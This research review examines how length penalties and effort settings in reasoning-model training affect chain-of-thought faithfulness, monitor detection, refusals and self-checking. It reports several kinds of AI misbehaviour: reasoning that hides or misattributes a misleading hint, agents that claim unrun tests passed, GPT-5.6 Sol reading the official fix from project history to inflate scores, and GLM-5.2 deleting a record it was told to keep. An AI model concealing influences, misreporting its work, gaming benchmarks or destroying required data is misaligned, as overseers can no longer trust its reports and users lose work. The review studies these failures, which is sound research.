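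Both results can be true, because a model can mention a hint while denying that it matters. It might write that the professor thinks the answer is C, add that it should reason independently, and then choose C anyway. The following made-up numbers show how the two measures can move in opposite directions:

| Out of 100 answers that switched to the hint | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
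| Reasoning never mentions the hint | 40 | 55 |
| Reasoning mentions the hint but claims independence | 40 | 10 |
| Reasoning gives the hint as a reason | 20 | 35 |

In this example, training would reduce mentions of the hint from 60 to 45 but increase admissions that it mattered from 20 to 35. Admissions are closer to what "faithful" means, since a chain of thought that mentions the hint but denies that it mattered is misleading. But a mention can still help a careful reader, who can see that the hint was there and ask whether it had an effect.

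The MATS researchers found the same rise in Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, which they had trained themselves. The more the penalty shortened a model's reasoning on MATH-500, the more often the model credited the hint on these quite different questions, and the relationship was roughly linear.

### How much of the rise comes from length?

If short responses were already more faithful, the penalty could have raised the average simply by making them more common. To estimate how much of the rise this could explain, the MATS researchers applied the original model's faithfulness at each length to the penalised model's mix of lengths.

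For example, suppose the original model is faithful in 40% of short responses and 20% of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each, so its average is 30%. If training makes 80% of responses short and changes nothing else, the average rises to 36%. If the researchers measure 45% instead, length explains 6 points of the 15-point rise and leaves 9 points, or 60%, unexplained. In the real experiment, about 59% of the rise was unexplained in the model with the strongest penalty.

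This control has the same weakness as the counts of "wait" in the previous section, because responses of equal length may answer questions of different difficulty. The test also covers only answers that switched to the hint, and the penalty may have changed which answers switched. Comparing the two models only on questions where both switched would remove much of this doubt.

The researchers looked for other explanations without much success. They tried to measure faithfulness from the model's internal activations, but couldn't do so reliably. The training problems didn't obviously explain the result either, because ordinary maths problems contain no hint to acknowledge. Among responses of similar length from a model trained without the penalty, those with more backtracking were more often faithful. The researchers speculate that a model can go back and forth between its own answer and the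 hinted one until it settles on an answer by citing the hint. But that wouldn't obviously explain why a penalty that reduces backtracking overall should make the model more faithful.

The researchers also asked each model afterwards whether the hint had been a significant input to its answer, using two opposite wordings to cancel out any bias towards answering yes. When its reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to report using it. This was still true when the penalised model was given reasoning written by the original model. In that case, though, it was explaining another model's answer, so the result may show only that training made it more likely to attribute answers to hints.

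### Predicting a model from its reasoning

A chain of thought can name the right factor and still be a poor guide to what the model will do next time. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured faithfulness by whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's other answers. In one task, the model reads a patient's record and judges whether the patient has diabetes. Another language model sees that answer and predicts what the first model will answer for a similar patient, once without its reasoning and once with it. The score is:

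gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the reasoning raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the observer's errors, which is a gain of 33%. The three original models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think, had gains between 29.8% and 38.4% over seven tasks.

The researchers trained each model on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure described earlier: ThinkPrune's token cap, L1's requested length and Kimi's comparison with the other rollouts. They tested the L1 models at requested lengths of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 resulting settings.

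| Model | Method | Change in reasoning length | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | L1 | About −70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Kimi's penalty | −75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Kimi's penalty | −65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

ThinkPrune also shortened reasoning by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B without lowering the gain. The amount of shortening therefore did not reliably predict how much of the gain was lost. Across all 15 settings, the change in gain correlated at 0.46 with the change in length, but at 0.87 with the change in how consistently the model answered the same question.

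A model's inconsistency limits how well any explanation can help an observer predict its answers. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and "no" otherwise, no observer can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time. In most settings where the gain fell, a drop in this maximum accuracy accounted for over half of the loss.

On the diabetes task, the original Olmo3-7B almost always followed the patient's glucose level, answering yes for every patient in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. Its reasoning correctly named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with a requested length of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes for 91% of patients in the diabetic range, about half of those in the prediabetic range and a quarter of those with normal glucose. The reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but the answers no longer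 reliably followed glucose. The gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

This is close to the original worry about confidence, since the explanations sounded just as definite while the answers had become less reliable. Fewer self-checks might be the reason, because a second look could catch a stray judgement before it became the answer, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't count checks, so this is only a guess. They also compared the trained models with the originals, so some of the inconsistency may come from reinforcement learning on mathematics in general. Consistency improved on some tasks. On one, predicting whether a bank's marketing will succeed, L1 training raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to at least 83%, and the gain rose by about 20 points.

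### Can a monitor still spot an outside influence?

Some developers want a second model, called a monitor, to read chains of thought and flag unwanted behaviour. This takes less information from the reasoning than predicting future answers does, because the monitor only has to find a sign that something outside the question affected the answer, and one sentence may be enough.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, the model learned the user's opinions from a message, or from material such as emails and browsing history, and might adjust its advice to suit them. In the second, a medical question came with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. A monitor then read only the reasoning. It scored well if it detected when the opinions or remark had influenced the model, without raising many false alarms. The best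 possible score was 1.

Chains of thought up to 70% shorter still revealed when a model was adapting to the user's views. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original. The shortest chains often began with a summary of the user, then linked the answer to the user's opinions. The trained models were no more likely than the originals to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Very short reasoning lowered scores more on the medical test. Most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three trained with L1's 512-token setting lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop depended on how much training had shortened the reasoning, rather than on its final length. Olmo3-7B at the 512-token setting wrote longer reasoning than the ThinkPrune version of Qwen3-8B, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83.

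The misleading remark's influence became harder to see in two ways. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B ignored the remark in its reasoning in 40% of responses, up from 6% before training. The model argued for the suggested answer on medical grounds, as if it had reached it independently. Qwen3-4B often cited the remark as support for a conclusion it seemed to have reached by itself. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. In one of them, the model wrote that colleagues had "correctly" identified the answer.

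This is hard to reconcile with the MATS result, in which penalised models acknowledged the hint more often. The MATS researchers had also shortened Qwen3-4B's output heavily, to about 15% of its original length, so the amount of compression doesn't obviously explain the difference. Their penalty applied only to right answers, while L1 asks for a particular length in the prompt. A medical question also gives a model plenty of material to justify a suggested answer. Running both tests on the same trained models would show which of these differences matters.

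Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two earlier experiments whose results also conflict. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed this in simple artificial tasks. MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, but their models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, probably because Chinese is written without spaces and a word count therefore misses much of its length.

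### Harmful requests and unanswerable questions

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared shortened models with their originals on four tests. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, and the score is the share of responses that an automatic judge rates as safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes with tools, so a lower score is better. FaithEval contains questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text and measures whether the model responds that they can't. MMLU-ProX tests general knowledge in 29 languages. Each shortened model was tested with the same prompts, settings and judge as its original.

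The widest comparison used Qwen3-8B. The methods for shortening reasoning included an instruction to "Be concise", both versions of L1, and TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning. The researchers also trained their own version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse responses.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | HarmBench, safe responses | Tokens on HarmBench | AgentHarm, harmful work completed | FaithEval, admits no answer |
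|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 682 | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| L1, exact length | 58.8% | 553 | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 505 | 61.3% | 76.2% |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 880 | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 500 | 54.3% | 75.0% |
| DPO | 65.0% | 648 | 55.4% | 75.0% |

L1's exact-length version gave unsafe responses to 40 more of the 400 harmful requests. The difference is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The automatic judge disagreed with human reviewers on about a tenth of 513 sampled responses, but it erred in both directions, and its errors could explain the whole gap only if it treated the two models differently. The increase on AgentHarm is less certain, because that test has only 176 tasks built from 44 basic requests.

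The same L1 model got 3.2 points better at admitting that a question had no answer, and 2.3 points better on the multilingual test. On a smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 had nearly the reverse effect. The HarmBench score hardly changed, falling from 21.5% to 20.3%, while the FaithEval score fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. A developer who had tested L1 on only one of these models would have been wrong about which problem to expect in the other.

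Zeng and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how a method shortens reasoning, and their length figures support this well. On HarmBench, responses were almost equally short with L1-Max and TokenSkip, but the score fell by three times as many points with L1-Max. The instruction to be concise made responses to harmful requests longer, and the score still fell. Thinkless, which trains a model to decide when to reason at length, also produced longer responses on FaithEval than the original 1.5B model, yet the score dropped from 53.2% to 36.4%.

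Researchers tested several ways of merging a reasoning model's parameters with those of another model, and some of the merged models were safer even though their responses were much shorter. Simple averaging cut the length of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's HarmBench responses by 84% and raised its safety score from 71.5% to 75.2%. Another method cut length by 68% but lowered the score to 62.0%.

The researchers suggest two ways shortening could cause harm. Further training may partly overwrite what a model learned about refusing, as other researchers have seen even with harmless training data. Or longer reasoning may help the model notice that a request is dangerous, and shortening may remove that chance. Neither explains the smaller drop with the "Be concise" instruction, which changed no parameters and made the reasoning longer, although chance could account for much of that drop.

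For L1, overwriting seems at least as likely an explanation as the loss of a safety check, because a model that spends many training steps on mathematics may get worse at refusing even without a length penalty. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a copy of Qwen3-8B with the same mathematics training and no length penalty.

Zeng and colleagues' combined score for safety and length deserves some caution. It squares the ratio of the new safety score to the old one, then multiplies by the square root of the factor by which responses got shorter. A result above 1 counts as a net benefit. When pruning halved the length of QwQ-32B-Preview's responses on HarmBench, the share of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, but the combined score was 1.02. Few developers would accept ten more unsafe responses per hundred harmful requests in return for shorter output. Zeng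 and colleagues also report the safety and length figures separately.

The DPO version gives some evidence that a model can become briefer without this damage. In its training pairs, the better response was also the shorter one. Qwen3-8B then used 19.3% fewer tokens on fairly easy mathematics and lost 3.8 points on HarmBench, a drop small enough to be chance. However, its HarmBench responses barely got shorter, and its AIME responses got slightly longer. The result for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is more impressive. Its HarmBench responses became 73% shorter, and its score rose from 71.5% to 82.2%. The training pairs came from general datasets of human and AI preferences, so some of that improvement may come from the data rather than the shortening method.

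### Refusals with and without a penalty

The MATS researchers had the control that Zeng and colleagues lacked. They compared versions of three models trained with and without the length penalty, using about 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. Another language model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with a warning, refusal with an explanation, and short, flat refusal.

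Flat refusals, which give no explanation, became more common in all three models, by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 3 for Nemotron-Nano-8B. They mostly replaced refusals with an explanation. The total share of requests refused changed only slightly, and the direction varied by model. The penalty shortened the models' refusals, much as it had shortened their arithmetic.

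This suggests that a length penalty doesn't in itself make a model accept harmful requests, and it makes overwriting a more plausible cause of L1's losses. The comparison isn't exact, because fraud is only one kind of harm and L1 uses a different reward. A flat refusal also has a drawback, because someone with a legitimate reason for asking doesn't learn what the model objected to or how to ask for something acceptable.

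### Agents that report unchecked work as done

An agent can also mislead its user about whether it checked its work, for example by reporting that a program passes its tests when it never ran them. None of the experiments described here links such false reports to pressure to shorten reasoning or save compute. Lewis-Lim and colleagues left out complex agent tasks, and AgentHarm measures whether a model does harmful work, not whether it describes its work truthfully.

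Length and time penalties would probably be only part of the cause. A time penalty can make it worthwhile to skip a slow test suite. But "all tests pass" and "I haven't run the tests" are about equally long, so neither penalty favours the false report over the true one. The false report has an advantage only if something else in training rewards it, such as a grader who prefers confident summaries and doesn't check the record of what the agent did. An agent trained with both a time penalty and such a grader could learn to skip the tests because of the penalty and to claim they passed because of the grader.

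In the closest case so far, the MATS refactoring task, the penalised model left out code without mentioning the omission in its reasoning. It did not falsely claim to have run a check.

A developer can test fairly easily for false reports of external checks. The agent's log records every test run, so a simple program can compare the claims in the final message with the commands the agent actually ran. Comparing two copies of an agent this way, one trained with a penalty on resource use and one without, would show whether the penalty makes false reports more common. An internal check, such as double-checking a calculation, leaves no such record outside the chain of thought, so a claim to have done one is much harder to verify once the reasoning is short.

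## Do developers of current models train and run them under this pressure?

Developers of several current open models report training with length penalties or token budgets. Most now tie this pressure to an effort setting, so users who want more checking can often get it by choosing a higher setting. Developers of the leading closed models offer such settings too, but say much less about how they train the models. Outsiders can measure how much those models write, but have to guess at the cause.

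### Beam

Beam, an open model from Reflection AI with 501 billion parameters, is far larger than the models in most of the experiments described so far. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty proportional to length and an effort level that sets the budget for each rollout. A rollout that uses up its budget is cut off and gets no reward for correctness. An extra check therefore always lowers the reward slightly, and near the end of the budget it risks losing the whole reward for correctness.

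Reflection also applies the length penalty to failed attempts. When a judge model flags a rollout as having passed its tests by cheating, Reflection removes the reward for correctness but keeps the length penalty, so the rollout scores the same as a failed one of equal length. Penalizing long failures can encourage the model to guess quickly on problems it rarely solves. Reflection reduced that risk by filtering out tasks the model nearly always failed. It also dropped tasks the model nearly always solved, where rollouts would have differed mainly in length.

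Reflection also sets time limits, which vary by task. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took more than an hour. The training system discards late rollouts instead of scoring them as failures, so a slow test suite doesn't count against the model, but a check that runs past the limit earns no reward either.

None of this made Beam's responses steadily shorter. While the mix of training tasks stayed the same, the median length varied by at most a third, and by less than 5% in the second half of training. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks solved at a given output length. The final model kept improving up to an effort level of 512, where it solved 41% of tasks, compared with 35% for a version from 79% of the way through training.

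Beam's continued gains are encouraging because the small models in Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiments stopped improving soon after their training cap. Beam may have learned to use a large budget because it was trained at many budgets. The scores don't measure how much of the extra output was checking.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a length penalty on both reasoning and agent tasks, but the model still overran its context with redundant self-verification. A length penalty therefore doesn't always eliminate useless rechecking. DeepSeek also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced penalty. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Speciale reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The lighter penalty may explain only part of that result, because Speciale was also trained only on reasoning data, with extra data and rewards for mathematical proofs.

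A user who wanted longer reasoning from V3.2 had to switch to a different model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes within one model, each with its own length penalty and context window during training. With *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek moved to a scale from 1 to 100. The effort number appears in the model's instructions, and training subtracts a penalty that depends on it:

- penalty = k × reasoning tokens ÷ reference length, up to a maximum of C
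- k = k₀ × e^(−(effort − lowest effort) ÷ τ)

Here k₀ is the penalty per token at the lowest effort used in training, and raising the effort by τ divides that penalty by about 2.7.

To illustrate the formula's effect on the 500-token check from earlier sections with invented numbers, suppose the penalty is 0.0002 per token at an effort of 25, the lowest level, and τ is also 25. The check adds 0.031 to the expected reward when 90% of first answers are right, and 0.195 when half are.

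| Effort | Penalty for the check | First answers 90% right | First answers 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | Skip | Check |
| 50 | 0.037 | Skip | Check |
| 75 | 0.014 | Check | Check |
| 100 | 0.005 | Check | Check |

As the user lowers the setting, a model trained this way should drop its least valuable checks first, if it can tell when its answer is doubtful. The developer determines the penalty at each setting, and even at 100 a check still carries a small one.

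DeepSeek compares each rollout only with others at the same effort level and subtracts their average reward. If it also divided by the standard deviation, k would cancel out in groups where every answer was right, so on easy problems a low effort setting would encourage brevity no more strongly than a high one. If the maximum penalty C were 0.5 in this example, a rollout at an effort of 25 would reach it after 2,500 tokens, and further checks would add no penalty. This cap protects checks in long solutions, but it also stops the penalty from discouraging repetition in them.

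Higher effort clearly improved the results, at the cost of roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens:

| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

On Terminal-Bench, the model failed nearly twice as many tasks at the lower setting. Most of the improvement was reached at an effort setting of 60 to 80. The final step to 100 made agent rollouts 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for marginal gains. DeepSeek says the setting controls how much agents explore and verify, but supports this with scores and lengths, not counts of checks.

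DeepSeek also penalizes time when several copies of the model work together, much as MiniMax does for a single agent. It estimates how long the longest chain of dependent steps takes, including tool time. A test that one copy runs while the others work may not lengthen that chain, but a final test of the combined code usually will, as it does for a single agent.

### Kimi and other open models

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, began using length penalties early. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes methods, including a length penalty, for turning a long-reasoning model into a short-reasoning one. The short version scored 94.6 on MATH-500, against 96.2 for the long version, and 60.8 on the harder AIME, against 77.5. Those models are now old, but the larger loss on harder problems is a familiar pattern.

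*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how several newer models implement effort levels. Kimi K3 was trained with a token budget for each problem and a penalty for exceeding it. In agent tasks, the budget covers the text of tool calls as well as reasoning, so running a test uses some of it. DeepSeek's penalty for V4.1-Flash, by contrast, counts only reasoning tokens.

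| Model | What the user sets | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | Effort level | Rollout budget and length penalty in training |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Effort from 1 to 100 | Penalty per token that falls as effort rises |
| Kimi K3 | Low, high or max | Penalty in training for exceeding a problem's budget |
| Inkling | Effort on a continuous scale | Cost per token in training |
| INTELLECT-2 | Number of tokens | Penalty in training for missing the target |
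| Qwen3 | Thinking budget | Interruption of the reasoning during use |

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) follows Aggarwal and Welleck's method, but uses a few fixed target lengths, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make the task easier for the model to learn.

K3 seems to have learned to be very brief on easy work. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), it used a median of 55 reasoning tokens on six coding tasks, compared with 351 and 195 for two models of the previous generation. A prompt that asked for deep thinking raised its reasoning about fifteenfold, so the brevity wasn't fixed. All 72 runs succeeded, so the tasks were too easy to show whether K3 had lost any useful checks. AI Beat (2026) reports that K2.7-Code, a coding model from the same family, used about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than K2.6 and scored higher.

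Penalizing extra work doesn't always reduce it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an agent trained with a penalty for repeated tool calls. Over 100 training steps, its task score rose from 47.3% to 53.0%, and its average rollout grew from 13.4 turns to 19.3. The reward for solving tasks evidently outweighed any pressure to finish in fewer turns. A penalty on repeated calls can still discourage checking if rerunning a test after a fix counts as a repeat.

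### Closed models

Anthropic's Claude models have effort levels from low to max, and Google's Gemini has a similar thinking-level setting. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six settings for each of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. These controls show that the companies expect customers to trade thoroughness for lower cost. They don't show whether the companies created the different levels with a length penalty, a token cap or something else.

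*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, cites a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the earlier Sonnet 4.5's best result on SWE-bench Verified while writing 76% fewer tokens. Because this compares two different models, it doesn't show how much accuracy or checking Opus 4.5 loses when its effort is lowered from high to medium.

In November 2026, the independent developer micjm measured a drop in reasoning in two OpenAI models. *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) compares each model's token use with that of its opponents on the same tasks in Agent Duel, a system in which models compete on real work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned about as much as their opponents, while GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reasoned far less. Changes this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0064 for Astra and p = 0.00013 for Sol).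 Total output also fell.

micjm infers that OpenAI tuned the models to save money and calls them "underthinking outliers". The data support the drop in reasoning much better than they support that explanation. OpenAI could have strengthened a length penalty, lowered a default effort setting, or trained models that need fewer steps. The drop also doesn't establish that the models check less, because an agent can run a test suite with very few reasoning tokens.

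### A low setting and a permanently brief model

A low effort setting and a strong length penalty in training can produce the same short answer. The effort setting lets the user decide for each request whether more checking is worth the extra tokens, but the user loses that choice if the model has learned to be brief at every setting.

The default effort setting matters because many users never change it. Kimi launched K3 with max effort as the default and added lower-effort modes later. A company that lowered its default would make the model check its work less for most customers, even without retraining it. When users complain that a model has become careless, a useful first test is to run it at a higher setting and see whether the checks return, which would show that the model can still make them.

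The two kinds of change aren't fully separate, because the model uses the same parameters at every effort level. A habit of stopping early that it learns at low effort could carry over to high effort, much as habits from hard problems seem to carry over to easy ones. Developers could test for this by training a copy without low-effort rollouts and comparing the two models at the highest effort setting.

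### What higher effort buys

Sun and colleagues tested eight current models at different settings, including three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. For some of the agent tasks, they had another language model label each step. In a sample of tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, all eight models made more checks at the highest setting than at the lowest. Checking also took up a larger share of the work, so the increase was not only due to longer rollouts. This is the most direct evidence that choosing a lower setting reduces checking.

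The extra checks weren't necessarily made on the tasks that needed them. Between low and high effort, Claude Sonnet 5's average on Terminal-Bench rose from 6.6 checks to 12.3 on tasks it solved at both settings, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Sun and colleagues correctly conclude that additional verification need not change the result, but these counts leave out all the tasks that the model failed at low effort and solved at high effort, where a useful extra check would appear.

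Some of the extra checking was wrong. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the official test for that requirement. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort but also rewrote a project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep.

The study also found many tasks that a model solved at a lower setting and failed at a higher one. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight tasks at "extra high" that it had solved at "high", and solved five that it had failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. But the researchers ran each agent task only once per setting. A model with an even chance of solving a task at either setting will solve it at the lower one and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time. In a follow-up with four runs per task, such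 reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. They are therefore weak evidence that more reasoning causes failures, though they remain a real risk for a user who runs a task once.

Higher scores can be misleading too. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, some of the apparent benefit of careful work came from finding the official fix, which an agent could look up in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

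Other benchmarks show that the value of effort depends on the model:

- In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, moving from low to high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%.
- On 38 "physics-wrong" tasks in *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning. Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored poorly.
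- In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, GPT-6 and Claude models gained at every step. Several others dipped by less than two points at higher settings, which could be chance. Qwen 3.8 Max sometimes ran out of context, so longer reasoning may have left it too little room to finish.

### Paying for effort only after a failure

Higher effort costs more even on tasks the model can solve at low effort. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, and the number of model calls nearly doubled. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at any setting, it made 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. Cutting internal reasoning led the agent to take more external steps, and it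 had to reread a growing record at each one.

Sun and colleagues therefore tried starting every task at the lowest reasoning setting and repeating it at the highest only if an outside check found that the first attempt had failed. These are the results on Terminal-Bench, compared with always using the highest setting:

| Model | Solved at highest setting | Solved with retry | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
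| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

The comparison favours the retry method because it gets two attempts at hard tasks, while the fixed setting gets one. Retrying at the same setting might have achieved some of the same gain. The method also depends on a reliable outside check, which a benchmark provides but many real tasks lack. Without one, somebody has to choose the setting in advance. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to pick an effort level from the task description, the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

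## Which training designs cut repetition and keep useful checks?

A higher effort setting produces more checking, both useful and useless. To cut repetition and keep the checks that catch errors, a developer needs a way to tell them apart. Researchers have tried using the position of a check, the difficulty of the problem, whether the answer got better or worse, and how well similar checks have worked. Others reward good checking instead of penalising bad checking.

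### Penalising what follows the first right answer

The method in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalises only the text that comes after the first right answer. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, a rollout that ends with the right answer earns:

reward = 1 − λ × (tokens after the first right answer ÷ all tokens)

A rollout that ends with a wrong answer has no length penalty. The researchers set λ to 1. Suppose two rollouts for 17 × 24 are both 2,000 tokens long and both end with 408:

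| | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
| After 800 tokens | Writes 408 | Writes 398 |
| By 2,000 tokens | Has rechecked and confirmed 408 | Has found the slip and written 408 |
| Tokens after the first right answer | 1,200 | 0 |
| Reward | 0.4 | 1 |

An ordinary length penalty would give both rollouts the same reward. This one does not penalize B's repair and cuts A's reward by more than half.

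The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on seven benchmarks. They fine-tuned two versions before reinforcement learning, one on its own shortest correct solutions and the other on solutions without the closing summary. They also trained the model with several older penalties, and some of these runs ended at nearly the same average length, which allows a fair comparison.

| Training | Average tokens | Average accuracy | AIME 2025 accuracy |
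|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8,298 | 69.9% | 68.5% |
| Cap of 8,000 tokens | 6,337 | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Post-answer penalty, shortest solutions | 6,349 | 69.0% | 63.9% |
| DAPO-style gradual penalty | 5,954 | 67.6% | 58.9% |
| Post-answer penalty, no summaries | 5,925 | 68.7% | 62.4% |
| Kimi's penalty | 4,583 | 64.8% | 50.2% |

At equal length, the post-answer penalty beat the cap by 0.4 points on average and the gradual penalty by 1.1. On AIME 2025 the margins were 2.0 and 3.5 points, so the design seems to protect something that matters on hard problems, though not everything, since both versions lost between 4.6 and 6.1 points on that test. On programming, the cap scored 73.1% against 71.7% for the post-answer penalty, with slightly shorter responses.

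A model can also avoid the penalty by checking its working before it states any answer, because the penalty starts only when the model writes the answer down. Checking earlier may be harmless, or even a good habit. But the researchers measure rechecking by counting how often the right answer appears in the reasoning, and that count would fall even if the model had only moved its checks earlier.

The trainer can apply the penalty only if there is an answer key and the answer is short enough to find in the text. The penalty therefore wouldn't work for a legal memo, which has no identifiable point at which it first became right.

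### The hindsight problem

At token 800 in both rollouts, the model has an answer but not enough information to be certain it is correct. The trainer, who has the answer key, then penalizes the recheck in one rollout but not the other.

This doesn't make the penalty useless, because training averages over many rollouts of both kinds. But the average depends mostly on the confirmations. Take the 500-token check from earlier sections, which repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones, and suppose the first answer takes 1,000 tokens. Confirming a right answer then costs λ ÷ 3. The check raises the expected reward only if λ is below these values:

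| First answer right | Repairs are free | Repairs cost the same as confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.104 | 0.100 |

When 90% of first answers are right, exempting repairs from the length penalty changes almost nothing, because the check confirms 891 right answers for every 40 wrong ones it repairs. At the researchers' setting of 1, a model that maximised reward would drop the check, even though checking removes nearly a third of the errors. When half of first answers are right, the model would keep the check only if repairs were exempt. The exemption therefore protects checks mainly on problems the model often gets wrong, and only if the model can recognise those problems.

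A check can be worth making even if it doesn't change the answer. A penalty on checks that leave the answer unchanged therefore has to be small, or it will discourage checking in general.

A trainer could instead judge a check by how likely the first answer was to be wrong. If five of the eight first answers in a group were wrong, rechecking was sensible in all eight rollouts, including the three where it only confirmed the answer. The penalty on confirmations could shrink as the share of wrong first answers rises. *Know When to Stop* suggests a similar penalty for future work, one that varies with difficulty or with the model's uncertainty.

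### Scaling the penalty to difficulty

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, already use difficulty, but in a rather odd way. Their method, ARLCP, counts words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in each rollout and treats the count as a measure of how hard the problem is. The reward is:

reward = correct × (1 − a × σ(reflection) − b × σ(length))

Both terms use the same S-shaped curve as Arora and Zanette's penalty, and compare the rollout with the right answers in its group. The weights a and b depend on the number of reflection words:

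| Reflection words | Weight on reflection, a | Weight on length, b |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 41 to 80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| More than 80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The weight on reflection triples as the words accumulate, so the formula does nearly the opposite of what Yu and colleagues describe, which is to allow more reflection on complex problems. Each rollout's own count of those words sets its weights, so two attempts at the same problem can fall into different difficulty classes.

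Shifting the weights also has little effect. They always add up to 0.2, so the shift matters only when a rollout is unusual in its length or its number of reflection words, but not both. A right answer of average length with 90 reflection words, one standard deviation above the average, loses 0.135 of its reward. It would lose 0.123 if both weights were fixed at 0.1.

Their ablation on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B fits this arithmetic:

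| Penalty | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection and length, varying weights | +5.8 points | −53.1% |
| Reflection and length, both fixed at 0.1 | +5.5 points | −47.5% |
| Reflection only | +5.6 points | −29.6% |
| Length only, fixed at 0.05 | +1.4 points | −58.1% |

Scaling by difficulty added 0.3 points. Penalising reflection words apparently added much more, since the run that penalised only length shortened responses by a similar amount but gained over 4 points less. Yu and colleagues don't report a run without any penalty, so the comparison between penalties is more informative than the gains over the original.

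A penalty based on counting words like "wait" can't distinguish useful checks from empty ones. A correct answer loses the same reward whether the model caught three mistakes or doubted three correct steps. The model could also avoid the penalty by rechecking without writing "wait".

The method carried over to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where DeepSeek-R1-7B used 41% fewer tokens and its score rose from 63.4% to 64.1%. On DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, average accuracy rose by 2.0 points, mostly because of GSM8K, the easiest set, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 48.5% to 44.6%. ARLCP needs an answer key for the final answer, but the trainer doesn't have to locate earlier answers in the reasoning.

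### Credit for each stretch of reasoning

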